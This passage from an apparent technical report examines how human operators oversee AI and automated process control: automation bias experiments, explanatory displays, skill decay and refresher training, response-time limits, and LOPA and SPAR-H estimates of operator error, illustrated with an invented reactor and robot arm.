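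Bahner's laboratory found a larger reduction in commission errors when people had recently met the same kind of failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a newer version of the spacecraft task. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students followed it, against 20.4% of those who had not seen it fail. These percentages represent only two and nine people. Whether the aid had given five or twenty correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

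Six of the eleven students who went wrong had not checked all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four of them seemed to have taken in little or nothing of what they saw, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". This is a serious problem for any employer who relies on checklists, because a record that the operator opened the right screen does not prove that she compared the numbers on it.

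The experiments support giving operators practice with every kind of failure the system can produce, but they do not establish whether the practice raised d′ or lowered the threshold for objecting. Bahner and colleagues counted missed faults and wrong repairs but did not report how often students objected when nothing was wrong. Someone who clicks on more readings may become better informed or merely more suspicious. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the experiments, in which some people in every group made errors, however they had trained.

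### Explanations that make checking easier

If people fail to check because checking takes effort, a better display may help more than a warning. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested one such display with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug. Each worker had up to 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and approve or reject each board. All the workers had a reference picture of a faultless board and an AI system's quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, saw only the score, while the others also saw a heatmap of where the AI system had detected a possible defect.

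| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the rates for good and defective boards) | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Correct AI outputs overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |

The last two rows are a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. They imply a d′ of about 2.6 for workers with the score alone and 4.1 for workers with heatmaps, while the threshold hardly changes. The imaginary second course in the reactor example produced the same pattern, but these workers had no training beyond a tutorial on the interface. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

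The first column shows that a company can make its results less accurate by adding a human check to an AI system. Workers who saw only the score were less accurate on average than the AI alone. They caught most of its errors, but they also overruled it on many boards that it had judged correctly. Because the AI was right about 195 times in 200, even a low rate of mistaken overrides added more errors than the workers corrected.

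The figures for wrong outputs rest on few cases. The AI's accuracy implies that it misjudged only about five of the 200 boards, so the difference between 86.4% and 96.9% is about half a board per worker. Senoner and colleagues also excluded two workers who had approved every board, the most extreme failure to check, though their findings held with those workers included. The share of defective boards, 14%, was higher than the workers would normally see.

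A second experiment in the same work shows that heatmaps do not always help people catch errors. In this experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. With heatmaps, they followed correct AI outputs 82.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% without them. But they overruled only 50.8% of the wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% without heatmaps. Their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones (d′) rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9. Mostly, the heatmaps made them more likely to agree with the AI. The factory task was probably easier to check because a worker can compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on a faultless board, while a radiologist has no such reference because lungs differ from patient to patient.

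*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that would explain the difference. Explanations keep people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking a suggestion easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A heatmap on a circuit board shows the worker where to look. If the reactor screen explained only that the controller chose the feed rate "because of the temperature trend", the operator would have nothing to compare. A graph of the current batch laid over the last ten good ones would let the operator see whether this batch differs.

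### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have mostly changed the interface or compared different kinds of people, so they give only indirect evidence about whether practising with failures works. They do suggest that people still show automation bias with newer AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, as did those with a favourable attitude to AI. The report adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, which fits the older finding that an early failure makes people check more.

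In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who worked without it. When the suggestions were labeled only as coming from an AI, tutors answered 66.0% of these questions incorrectly and online participants 75.5%. Expertise helped, but the tutors' error rate was still high for people working in their own field.

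Better displays can also change how readily people override the AI without making them much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four interfaces that presented AI advice in increasing detail. Participants followed 67.8% of correct advice with the simplest interface and 77.4% with the most detailed, but the share of incorrect advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. By the formula above, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 0.4, both very low. Over the whole experiment, about two-thirds of the advice that participants overrode was correct.

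The closest recent evidence on training comes from the military. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. The academy teaches all its students about AI, so its courses may partly explain this. But it also selects its students, and cadets expect to use such systems in combat. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

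None of this overturns the process-control experiments or repeats them with a learned system. Citing earlier work, Sterz and colleagues write that training overseers and showing people how confident the system is both seem to have inconsistent benefits.

### From the laboratory to an eight-hour shift

A laboratory experiment with random assignment can show that a particular kind of practice changed a particular kind of error, but not how many faults an operator would catch at four in the morning. The students in Bahner's experiment met a fault about every seven minutes for 100 minutes, whereas a harmful setting occurs about every three hours and twenty minutes in the reactor example. The students had no night shifts, production targets or colleagues to consult, and they knew somebody was observing them. In the 45-person experiment, the test came a week after training, but an operator may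 wait a year or more for a real failure.

Laboratories may exaggerate the problem in other ways. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found it used online workers who had no stake in the result and good reason to hurry. Engineering students running an imaginary spacecraft fall somewhere between these experts and online workers. In laboratories, more automation commonly makes people worse at handling its failures, but human-factors researchers disagree about whether this holds for experienced operators in realistic simulators.

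Faults are too rare for a plant to compare groups of operators using its own records. To distinguish an 80% hit rate from a 90% one by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 200 harmful settings for each group. At the rate in the example, one reactor would take 83 shifts to produce them, and an engineer would have to identify every harmful setting afterwards, including those nobody objected to. A simulator can present 200 faults in days.

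The test should also include sound settings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested prompts that make people think before accepting AI-generated text, offers a simple example. Participants reviewed five pieces of work, three with errors and two without, and the researchers scored missed errors and needless rejections separately. A plant that tested its operators this way would at least know whether a course had made them better at spotting errors or only more suspicious. It would have to test them at the end of a night shift to learn how well they perform then.

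## Keeping the skill to take over

Suppose the reactor operator notices the slow rise to 127 °C and switches the controller to manual. She now has to set the feed rate and temperature for a reaction running faster than any she has seen, and she may not have controlled the unit by hand for a year. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The classic argument that industrial automation causes skill decay is much older than learned controllers.

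### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process plant can make its operators both more important and less able to do their job. Her reasoning has four steps.

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the ones they cannot.
2. The operator therefore stops controlling the process routinely, and unused abilities deteriorate.
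3. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions.
4. The job therefore demands more skill than ordinary manual control, from someone who practises less.

Bainbridge used studies of operators moving a process from one level to another to illustrate how skill deteriorates. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the process swing above and below the target. She argued that an experienced operator who has only watched an automated process for a long time may become an inexperienced one. In the reactor, the operator might cut the feed, see no immediate effect, cut it again and then find the temperature falling too far. The operator would not know whether the new raw material or her own corrections had caused the swing.

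According to Bainbridge, teaching theory in a classroom does not solve this. People who study a process without practical exercises understand little of it and remember less. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge's argument applies less to plants where alarms are frequent, because operators there get plenty of practice in thinking about the process and controlling it. The most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. She drew on earlier research and examples from plants, and did not test the whole argument in an experiment.

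### Which abilities fade

To take over the reactor, the operator needs the manual skill to adjust the feed smoothly and the procedural memory to carry out the steps of a start-up or shutdown in the right order. She also needs to be able to diagnose why the temperature is rising. When no procedure fits, she has to work out what to do from her knowledge of the process, such as how long the reactor takes to respond to a change in feed.

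Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested several of these abilities in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flying hours, 623 of them in the previous year, but little recent practice without automation. Only two said they at least sometimes flew with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, which calculates the control movements a pilot should make. None practised navigating with the older radio equipment. Bainbridge's claim that automation removes practice held for these pilots, even though they flew regularly.

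Pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact in a full flight simulator. During the arrival phase, pilots flying by hand without the flight director strayed from their assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They strayed from their assigned course once in 48 opportunities.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Nearly all could still tune and follow the radio equipment. The serious errors came from losing track of where they were in the procedure and what had to happen next.

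Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, and made instruments fail. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but often failed to respond correctly. When the altimeter was faulty, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit worked. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

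Bainbridge's argument therefore seems to apply more strongly to diagnosis and keeping track of a procedure than to hand skill, at least among people who once learned the hand skill thoroughly. But Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation and had not tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so some may never have been good at diagnosing false readings. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. This suggests that following the automation closely helps preserve the skill, but a correlation among 16 people cannot establish it.

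Manual skills fade if people stop using them altogether. The review *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Without practice, people lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. An operator returning to manual control might therefore work fast enough to seem competent while making more mistakes.

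These figures look worse than Casner's, probably because his pilots had far more experience than most people in skill experiments and had never stopped flying. A plant shouldn't adopt six and a half months as its interval between refresher courses, because the averages cover many kinds of task and the average person has already lost half the benefit by then.

### Refresher training in a simulated plant

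Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, tested refresher training in two experiments, each with 68 people, on starting up a simulated process plant. In the first, people who practised the start-up again and people who had to demonstrate it both kept their skill, though demonstrating it took more mental effort. In the second, people either rehearsed the procedure without performing it or took a test of their knowledge. Both groups remembered the procedure but became somewhat worse at carrying it out. A written test of operators' readiness could miss this loss.

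The same researchers, Frank and Kluge, later compared refresher methods directly in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018). They trained 240 engineering students for two hours to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The basic procedure had 13 steps, such as opening a valve to a set flow once a tank had filled, and the students had three or four minutes to complete it while also monitoring a tank level. A week later, most had a roughly 30-minute refresher, and in the third week they all started up the plant without help.

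The table gives the share of possible mistakes that students made in that final start-up.

| Task | Hands-on practice | One test run | Written exercises | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Students who had practised by hand made the fewest mistakes in all three tasks. On the fixed sequence, they made about four of the 15 possible mistakes, compared with eight for students without a refresher. But the difference between students who had practised by hand and those who had taken a test was statistically significant only for the second task. In that task, the students who had taken the test produced more gas on average than those who had practised, although this difference could have been due to chance.

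The comparison also favours practice because students in the practice group started up the plant four times with the manual beside them, whereas those in the test group did it once without help. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra runs. The experiment still supports having operators rehearse a rare procedure by performing it. It is weaker evidence of how quickly an experienced operator forgets, since these students had learned the task in a single session.

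### Doctors working without their AI

The pilots and students used conventional automation. Some of the most direct evidence on learned systems comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

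The doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, so expertise evidently does not rule out such a decline. However, the study had no comparison centres without AI, so something else that changed over the same months may explain the decline. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the decline, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall.

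In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part for them. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and recording performance with and without it separately. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating and asked for better-controlled trials.

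A larger Norwegian trial found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of colonoscopies before they used AI and 30.0% after it was taken away. The less experienced doctors gained experience during the trial, which may have hidden some loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

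Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the decline may come from a temporary habit of waiting for the AI's marks, which disappears once people know the marks are not coming back. The trials also used different AI systems and different measures of detection, so this explanation is still a guess.

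If the Polish study is right, it is the more relevant one for a factory. An operator whose controller fails mid-shift was using it an hour earlier and expects it back the next day, so she doesn't have weeks to readjust. But searching a video image for growths is a different task from stabilising a reactor, and a plant manager can't work out from either trial how much skill the operators have lost.

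### What industry has to go on

Recent evidence from industry is more limited and mostly concerns refresher training. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) report two field studies in the chemical industry, which they say lacks refresher training standards comparable to those in aviation and shipping. In one, 24 trainee chemical technicians rehearsed emergencies in virtual reality, and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people practised teamwork skills through a game at work, with promising results. The studies show that such training can fit into a working plant, but they were small and did not measure whether AI had eroded anyone's skills.

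Governments have nevertheless begun to treat the loss of skill as a risk. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Staff also need those skills for security reasons, because a plant that suspects someone has tampered with its controller may have to switch it off on every unit at once.

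### Running the process by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since skilled operators know they can take over if they must.

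Suppose the invented reactor runs all year in three eight-hour shifts, an operator controls it by hand for half an hour per shift, and it makes 4% less resin during that time. Manual running then takes up 6.25% of the year and reduces annual output by 0.25%, or about 22 hours of production, slightly more than the 20 hours lost to one trip. The policy would roughly make up for the lost production if it prevented one trip a year, but not if the practice itself caused one.

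An hour a month for each of five operators would lose the plant only about two and a half hours of production a year. The refresher experiments can't show whether that is enough, because they tested beginners after a couple of weeks. A plant could find out by testing its own operators in a simulator after different intervals.

How operators spend that hour also matters. Casner and colleagues found that pilots commonly practised by moving the controls themselves while following the flight director display, and judged that this probably isn't enough to keep their instrument-reading skills sharp. The reactor operator would do much the same if she typed in the targets that the AI displayed. To practise judgement, she would have to hide those targets and choose her own. Even then, an hour of manual control on a quiet afternoon mainly exercises hand skill, which the pilots had retained best.

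### Simulators and following along

Operators need a simulator to practise diagnosing serious faults, because nobody can responsibly create such faults in a live reactor. Bainbridge considered a primitive simulator good enough for teaching the basic behaviour of a process. If operators must recognise a fault from changes over time, as with the slow rise in the reactor, the simulator has to reproduce those changes. Training them to react quickly and accurately requires a high-fidelity simulator, which costs more. The plant also has to pay someone to watch the units while the operators train, and update the simulator when the process or the AI controller changes.

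No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. The results from Casner's pilots support her advice, since those who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. A chemical plant that rehearses the same three emergencies every year may be making the same mistake.

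A cheaper method is for operators to keep working out the answer themselves while the AI runs the process. Airlines already expect crews to check some of the flight computer's results with their own rough calculations. The reactor operator could write down the feed rate she would choose before looking at the AI's choice, and then find out the reason for any difference. This takes a few minutes and uses no resin. But Casner and colleagues doubt that people can easily keep their minds on a system that seldom fails, so operators would probably stop doing the exercise unless a supervisor discussed their answers with them.

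### Rotation, staged handover and experienced staff

Some plants have units that still need frequent manual control. Rotating operators through those units, or through the team that handles start-ups, gives them real practice without switching off any AI. But each person then spends less time on any one unit. Frank and Kluge describe a theory of memory in which newly learned procedures compete with older ones and make them harder to recall. Rotation might therefore maintain operators' general knowledge of the process while making it harder for them to remember the exact start-up sequence of a particular reactor. It works best between similar units, with a short refresher before each move.

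New operators, by contrast, may have no manual skill to maintain. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on hand-flying skill assume thorough initial training and may not hold if airlines reduce it. In a staged handover, new operators would first run the reactor by hand under supervision, then use the AI for advice, and supervise it alone only after showing that they could take over. This would slow production for months and take up an experienced colleague's time.

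But early use of AI may also help learners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, and the trainees still did the procedure themselves while the AI pointed things out, so its role was closer to that of an adviser than of a controller that does the work.

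Retaining people who ran the plant before automation gives a plant time to put these measures in place. They can coach new operators and help design realistic simulator exercises. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review of research on complex skills, lists experience among the factors that help people retain a skill and apply it to new situations. But experienced operators also get out of practice, cannot be on every shift, and eventually retire, so a plant that keeps a few of them and changes nothing else only postpones the problem.

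### When manual practice is dangerous or impossible

Practising on a live process exposes people to the risk that practice is meant to reduce. An operator whose skills have faded may make the reactor unstable and cause a real trip. The colonoscopy researchers faced a similar objection, that patients examined on AI-off days may lose the benefit of the AI. Budzyń and colleagues replied that randomised trials had found such a benefit but many observational studies had not. A plant manager who knows that the AI controls the reactor better than people do cannot argue that its benefit is uncertain.

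The objection is a good reason to choose carefully where and when people practise. Operators who have not run the reactor by hand for a year should start in the simulator. On the live unit, they could work in stable conditions, within a narrow temperature band, with a second operator present and the independent safety system active. If the temperature left the band, they would hand control back to the AI or shut the unit down. Where even a small error could release toxic gas, the simulator may be the only acceptable place to practise.

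Some processes are beyond manual control. Kluge, Nazir and Manca, in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, discuss software that continuously adjusts a whole plant towards an economic optimum. Operators once needed fewer actions, concentrated in one area, to understand and control a process, but this software may make hundreds of linked adjustments that nobody could reproduce by hand.

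These operators can still learn to bring the plant to a simpler and safer state. In the reactor, this might mean capping the feed, or switching from the AI to a conventional controller that yields less resin but follows rules a technician can read. The plant would have to keep that controller working, and operators would have to practise the switch. They could skip training on the fine adjustments that only the AI can make, and spend the hours on diagnosis.

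Even this is too much to expect of people if failures develop within seconds. Bainbridge concluded that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

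## Having enough time to act

An operator who notices a fault and knows how to correct it may still act too late. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of the fault to the harm it would cause. The response has five parts, all of which must fit into that time.

1. **Detecting:** the operator sees the reading or hears the alarm.
2. **Diagnosing:** she works out what is wrong.
3. **Deciding:** she chooses an action, perhaps after asking a supervisor.
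4. **Acting:** she presses a button, enters a value or walks to a valve.
5. **Waiting for the process to respond:** the temperature, level or machine changes only after a delay.

Training can shorten the first four parts. The equipment and the physics of the process determine the fifth.

A plant should count the time available to act from when its operators reliably notice the type of fault in question, which it can find out with the signal-detection tests described earlier. In the reactor example, the temperature rose for two hours before it reached 127 °C. An engineer reading the records afterwards might say that the operator had two hours to act, even though she had no alarm and each reading looked normal.

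### Twelve minutes at the reactor

Suppose the temperature rose slowly at first because the feed tank still held some of the old raw material. When that runs out, the undiluted new material reacts much faster. The alarm sounds at 130 °C, and 12 minutes later the temperature will reach the trip point of 140 °C. The times in the table are invented.

| Part of the response | What happens | Minutes |
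|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The operator turns from another unit and reads the alarm | 1 |
| Diagnosing | She checks feed, cooling and the temperature trend, and rules out a faulty sensor | 5 |
| Deciding | She chooses manual control and a lower feed rate | 1 |
| Acting | She switches to manual and enters the new targets | 1 |
| Waiting | Material already in the reactor keeps reacting before the temperature levels off | 3 |
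| **Total** | | **11** |

The reactor takes three minutes to respond, so the operator has to finish acting by the ninth minute to prevent a trip at the twelfth. She has one minute to spare, so if an alarm on another unit occupies her for two minutes, the reactor trips.

Johnsen and Park would consider this plan too optimistic. If the first four parts took 10 minutes, the upper end of their estimate, the total would be 13 minutes. As part of their evidence, they cite EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, for the claim that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour. This limit on workload gives only a rough idea of how long one response takes.

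Johnsen and Park also cite US Airways Flight 1549, which lost power in both engines after hitting birds and landed on the Hudson River. The experienced pilots, in a well-designed cockpit, took two minutes to decide what to do. Johnsen and Park treat this as an exceptional minimum, and argue that nobody should blame operators who had less than 3 to 10 minutes to understand a new situation. One successful landing can't establish a lower limit for everyone, but it gives little reason to expect an operator with three units to decide faster.

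The reactor operator could save about five minutes by capping the feed as soon as the alarm sounds and looking for the cause afterwards, though this would waste some resin. Operators can learn such a rule quickly. However, if the right response to an alarm is always the same, a simple automatic controller can usually carry it out faster and more reliably.

### Less than a second at the robot

Suppose a robot arm swings at 2 metres per second towards a worker standing 1.5 metres away. It will hit the worker in 0.75 seconds. After a stop signal, the arm takes 0.3 seconds to come to rest and could travel up to 0.6 metres in that time. The operator therefore has 0.45 seconds to see the movement, realise that it is wrong and press the emergency stop.

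People can press a button in roughly a quarter of a second if they are waiting for a light and already have a finger on the button. The operator of a robot arm will take longer, because the arm moves all day, nearly always correctly, so she isn't waiting for one particular signal and her hand is probably somewhere else. Practice might make her slightly faster, but only if she watched the arm without a break for the whole shift. People cannot do that, so an employer cannot rely on her to prevent a collision.

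An automatic system can detect that a person is too close and cut the power to the arm without diagnosing the problem. If detection takes 0.1 seconds and stopping takes 0.3 seconds, the arm travels at most 0.8 metres, so it stops at least 0.7 metres short of the colleague. If he were walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, he would cover another 0.64 metres, so the system would have to react when he was at least 1.44 metres away. Engineers can measure these speeds and times, add a margin for error and test the result before anyone works near the robot.

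A detector that uses a learned model may fail to recognise someone, for example in poor light. The operator cannot make up for this, because she would still have less than half a second to act. A pressure-sensitive mat or a laser scanner that stops the arm whenever anything enters the area would be a better backup.

People still have safety work to do around such a robot, but they do it over hours or weeks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over a longer period and then redesign or retrain it. Technicians could test the detector every shift, investigate unexplained stops and keep the arm switched off when the detector fails.

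### Counting a person as a layer of protection

Chemical companies already have a method for deciding how much to rely on an operator. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply this by the probability that each independent safeguard fails to stop it, known as the probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the AI controller seriously misjudges a raw material once a year. If the operator fails to respond correctly one time in 10, and the automatic trip fails one time in 100, the reactor overheats dangerously 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once every 1,000 years.

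*Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes a table of claimed failure rates. It lists operator action at 0.1 failures per demand as typical and 0.01 as the best case. The guidance adds that supporting equipment, such as the alarm system, must be of matching reliability. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, restricts the ordinary control system, including what operators do through it, to a risk reduction factor below 10, according to a presentation by HSE (2016). This means engineers may not assume that this layer fails less than one time in 10.

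Engineers may use these figures only if the human response meets the same conditions as any other protection layer. *LOPA and Human Factors* lists these conditions, which apply to an operator as follows.

- **Independence:** whatever caused the problem, or disabled another safeguard, must not also disable the operator's response.
- **Capability:** the response must be strong enough and fast enough to prevent the harm.
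- **Maintenance:** operators must keep in practice, since skills decay.
- **Validation:** the plant must have evidence for the failure probability it claims.
- **Documentation and audit:** the plant must record all of this and check it periodically.

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, an abstract from a process-safety conference, names the operator's time to respond, training, human factors and the alarm's reliability as the main influences on the failure probability. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) adds that the person must be physically able to do the task. It also points out that operators are almost always doing other tasks when an alarm comes. This matters even when the response is one simple action.

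*Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) gives the example of a plant that pumps liquid from spherical storage tanks, where an operator might fail to switch tanks before one runs low. The ordinary level reading and its alarm do not count as a safeguard, because the operator was already relying on that reading when the mistake occurred. A low-level alarm from the separate safety system's sensor counts because it is independent and leaves the operator more than 60 minutes to switch tanks.

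According to HSE's presentation, an operator's response can lose its independence if the operator uses the same final device, such as a valve, as another protection layer, if the alarm depends on the ordinary control system's sensor, or if the operator has other demands on their time. All three could apply in the reactor example. The operator reduces the feed through the valve that the automatic trip closes, her alarm may use the AI controller's temperature sensor, and she watches two other units. Under these rules, the plant could not count her response as a protection layer, and its estimate for dangerous overheating would rise from once in 1,000 years to once in 100.

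A plant could fix this with a second shut-off valve, a separate sensor for the alarm and an operator who has no other units to watch. Adding the sensor and valve might cost less than the extra wages over several years. Poor alarm systems are also common. Johnsen and Park report that when Norway's petroleum regulator audited alarms in 2021 and 2022, it criticized all but one installation.

A plant would need to run 29 realistic drills without a failure to be 95% confident that its operators fail no more than one time in 10. It would need 299 to be equally confident that they fail no more than one time in 100. Some companies don't count a human response as a layer of protection because they find human error so hard to estimate and measure, according to *LOPA and Human Factors*. For companies that do, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* includes a process for managing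 the alarms operators depend on.

### Estimating error with SPAR-H

LOPA usually assigns one round number to the chance that an operator will make an error. SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) adjusts that number to the conditions. Risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use it to estimate the chance of human error in nuclear plants, and the current version is in a 2005 report, NUREG/CR-6883. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) explains where the method's values come from.

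An analyst first decides whether a task is diagnosis or action. Diagnosis covers detecting a problem and deciding what to do, and has a base error probability of 0.01. Action has a base of 0.001. The analyst then rates eight conditions and multiplies the base by a number for each:

error probability = base × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier 8

The table lists the multipliers for diagnosis. An ordinary rating is always ×1.

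| Condition | Worse than ordinary | Better than ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: certain failure; barely adequate: ×10 | Extra: ×0.1; expansive: ×0.1 to ×0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: ×5; high: ×2 | – |
| Complexity | High: ×5; moderate: ×2 | Obvious diagnosis: ×0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low: ×10 | High: ×0.5 |
| Procedures | None: ×50; incomplete: ×20; poor: ×5 | Organised by symptom: ×0.5 |
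| Interface | Missing or misleading: ×50; poor: ×10 | Good: ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: certain failure; degraded: ×5 | – |
| Work processes | Poor: ×2 | Good: ×0.8 |

The ratings for time go back to an older nuclear method called THERP. An operator with only one minute to diagnose an event is assigned a failure probability of 1. Twenty minutes is rated as barely adequate, 30 minutes as ordinary, an hour as extra and a day as expansive. The NRC's step-by-step guidance also requires analysts to account for dependence between errors, since someone who has misread one alarm may be more likely to misread the next.

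If all eight conditions are ordinary, the probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01. It is 0.5, or 50 times as high, for a highly trained operator with barely adequate time and a poor interface. The table shows the effect of changing each condition.

| Training | Time | Interface | Calculation | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| High | Barely adequate | Poor | 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 × 10 | 0.5 |
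| High | Ordinary | Poor | 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 | 0.05 |
| High | Barely adequate | Ordinary | 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 | 0.05 |
| High | Ordinary | Misleading | 0.01 × 0.5 × 50 | 0.25 |
| Low | Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.01 × 10 | 0.1 |

(Boring and Blackman's own table gives 0.05 for a highly trained operator in otherwise ordinary conditions, but 0.01 × 0.5 is 0.005, so this is presumably a misprint.)

When time is short and the display is misleading, extra training still helps, because an operator with ordinary training would be certain to make an error. But it cannot make up for either problem. A poorly trained operator with enough time and a clear display makes a fifth as many errors as a highly trained one who lacks both. If the time is inadequate, failure is certain regardless of training.

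The reactor operator has 12 minutes to respond, less than the 20 that count as barely adequate. If she also has a poor interface, 0.5 is probably a more realistic failure probability than the usual 0.1. With that figure, the LOPA calculation gives one dangerous overheating in 200 years instead of one in 1,000, assuming for now that her response is independent.

### How far to trust the numbers

SPAR-H's designers chose the multipliers, so the calculation illustrates their view of training but does not prove it. They took many values from THERP and used expert judgment where THERP had no suitable figure. Boring and Blackman say that most of the values added in 1999 for conditions that improve performance have no direct link to THERP or to empirical data. The designers deliberately kept the benefits of these conditions small, so the method may understate what excellent training can do.

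Even the multipliers that SPAR-H takes from THERP sometimes come from quite different tasks. The ×10 for a poor interface comes from people choosing the wrong valve because its label was ambiguous. SPAR-H applies the same multiplier to diagnosis, although misreading a label is a different mistake from misunderstanding a process. The ×5 for a highly complex task comes from responding to six alarms at once.

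Multiplication may also be the wrong way to combine the conditions. A poor interface makes diagnosis slower, so an analyst who penalises both the interface and the lack of time may count part of the same problem twice. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the conditions may overlap and that their effects may not multiply. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) address this overlap in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*.

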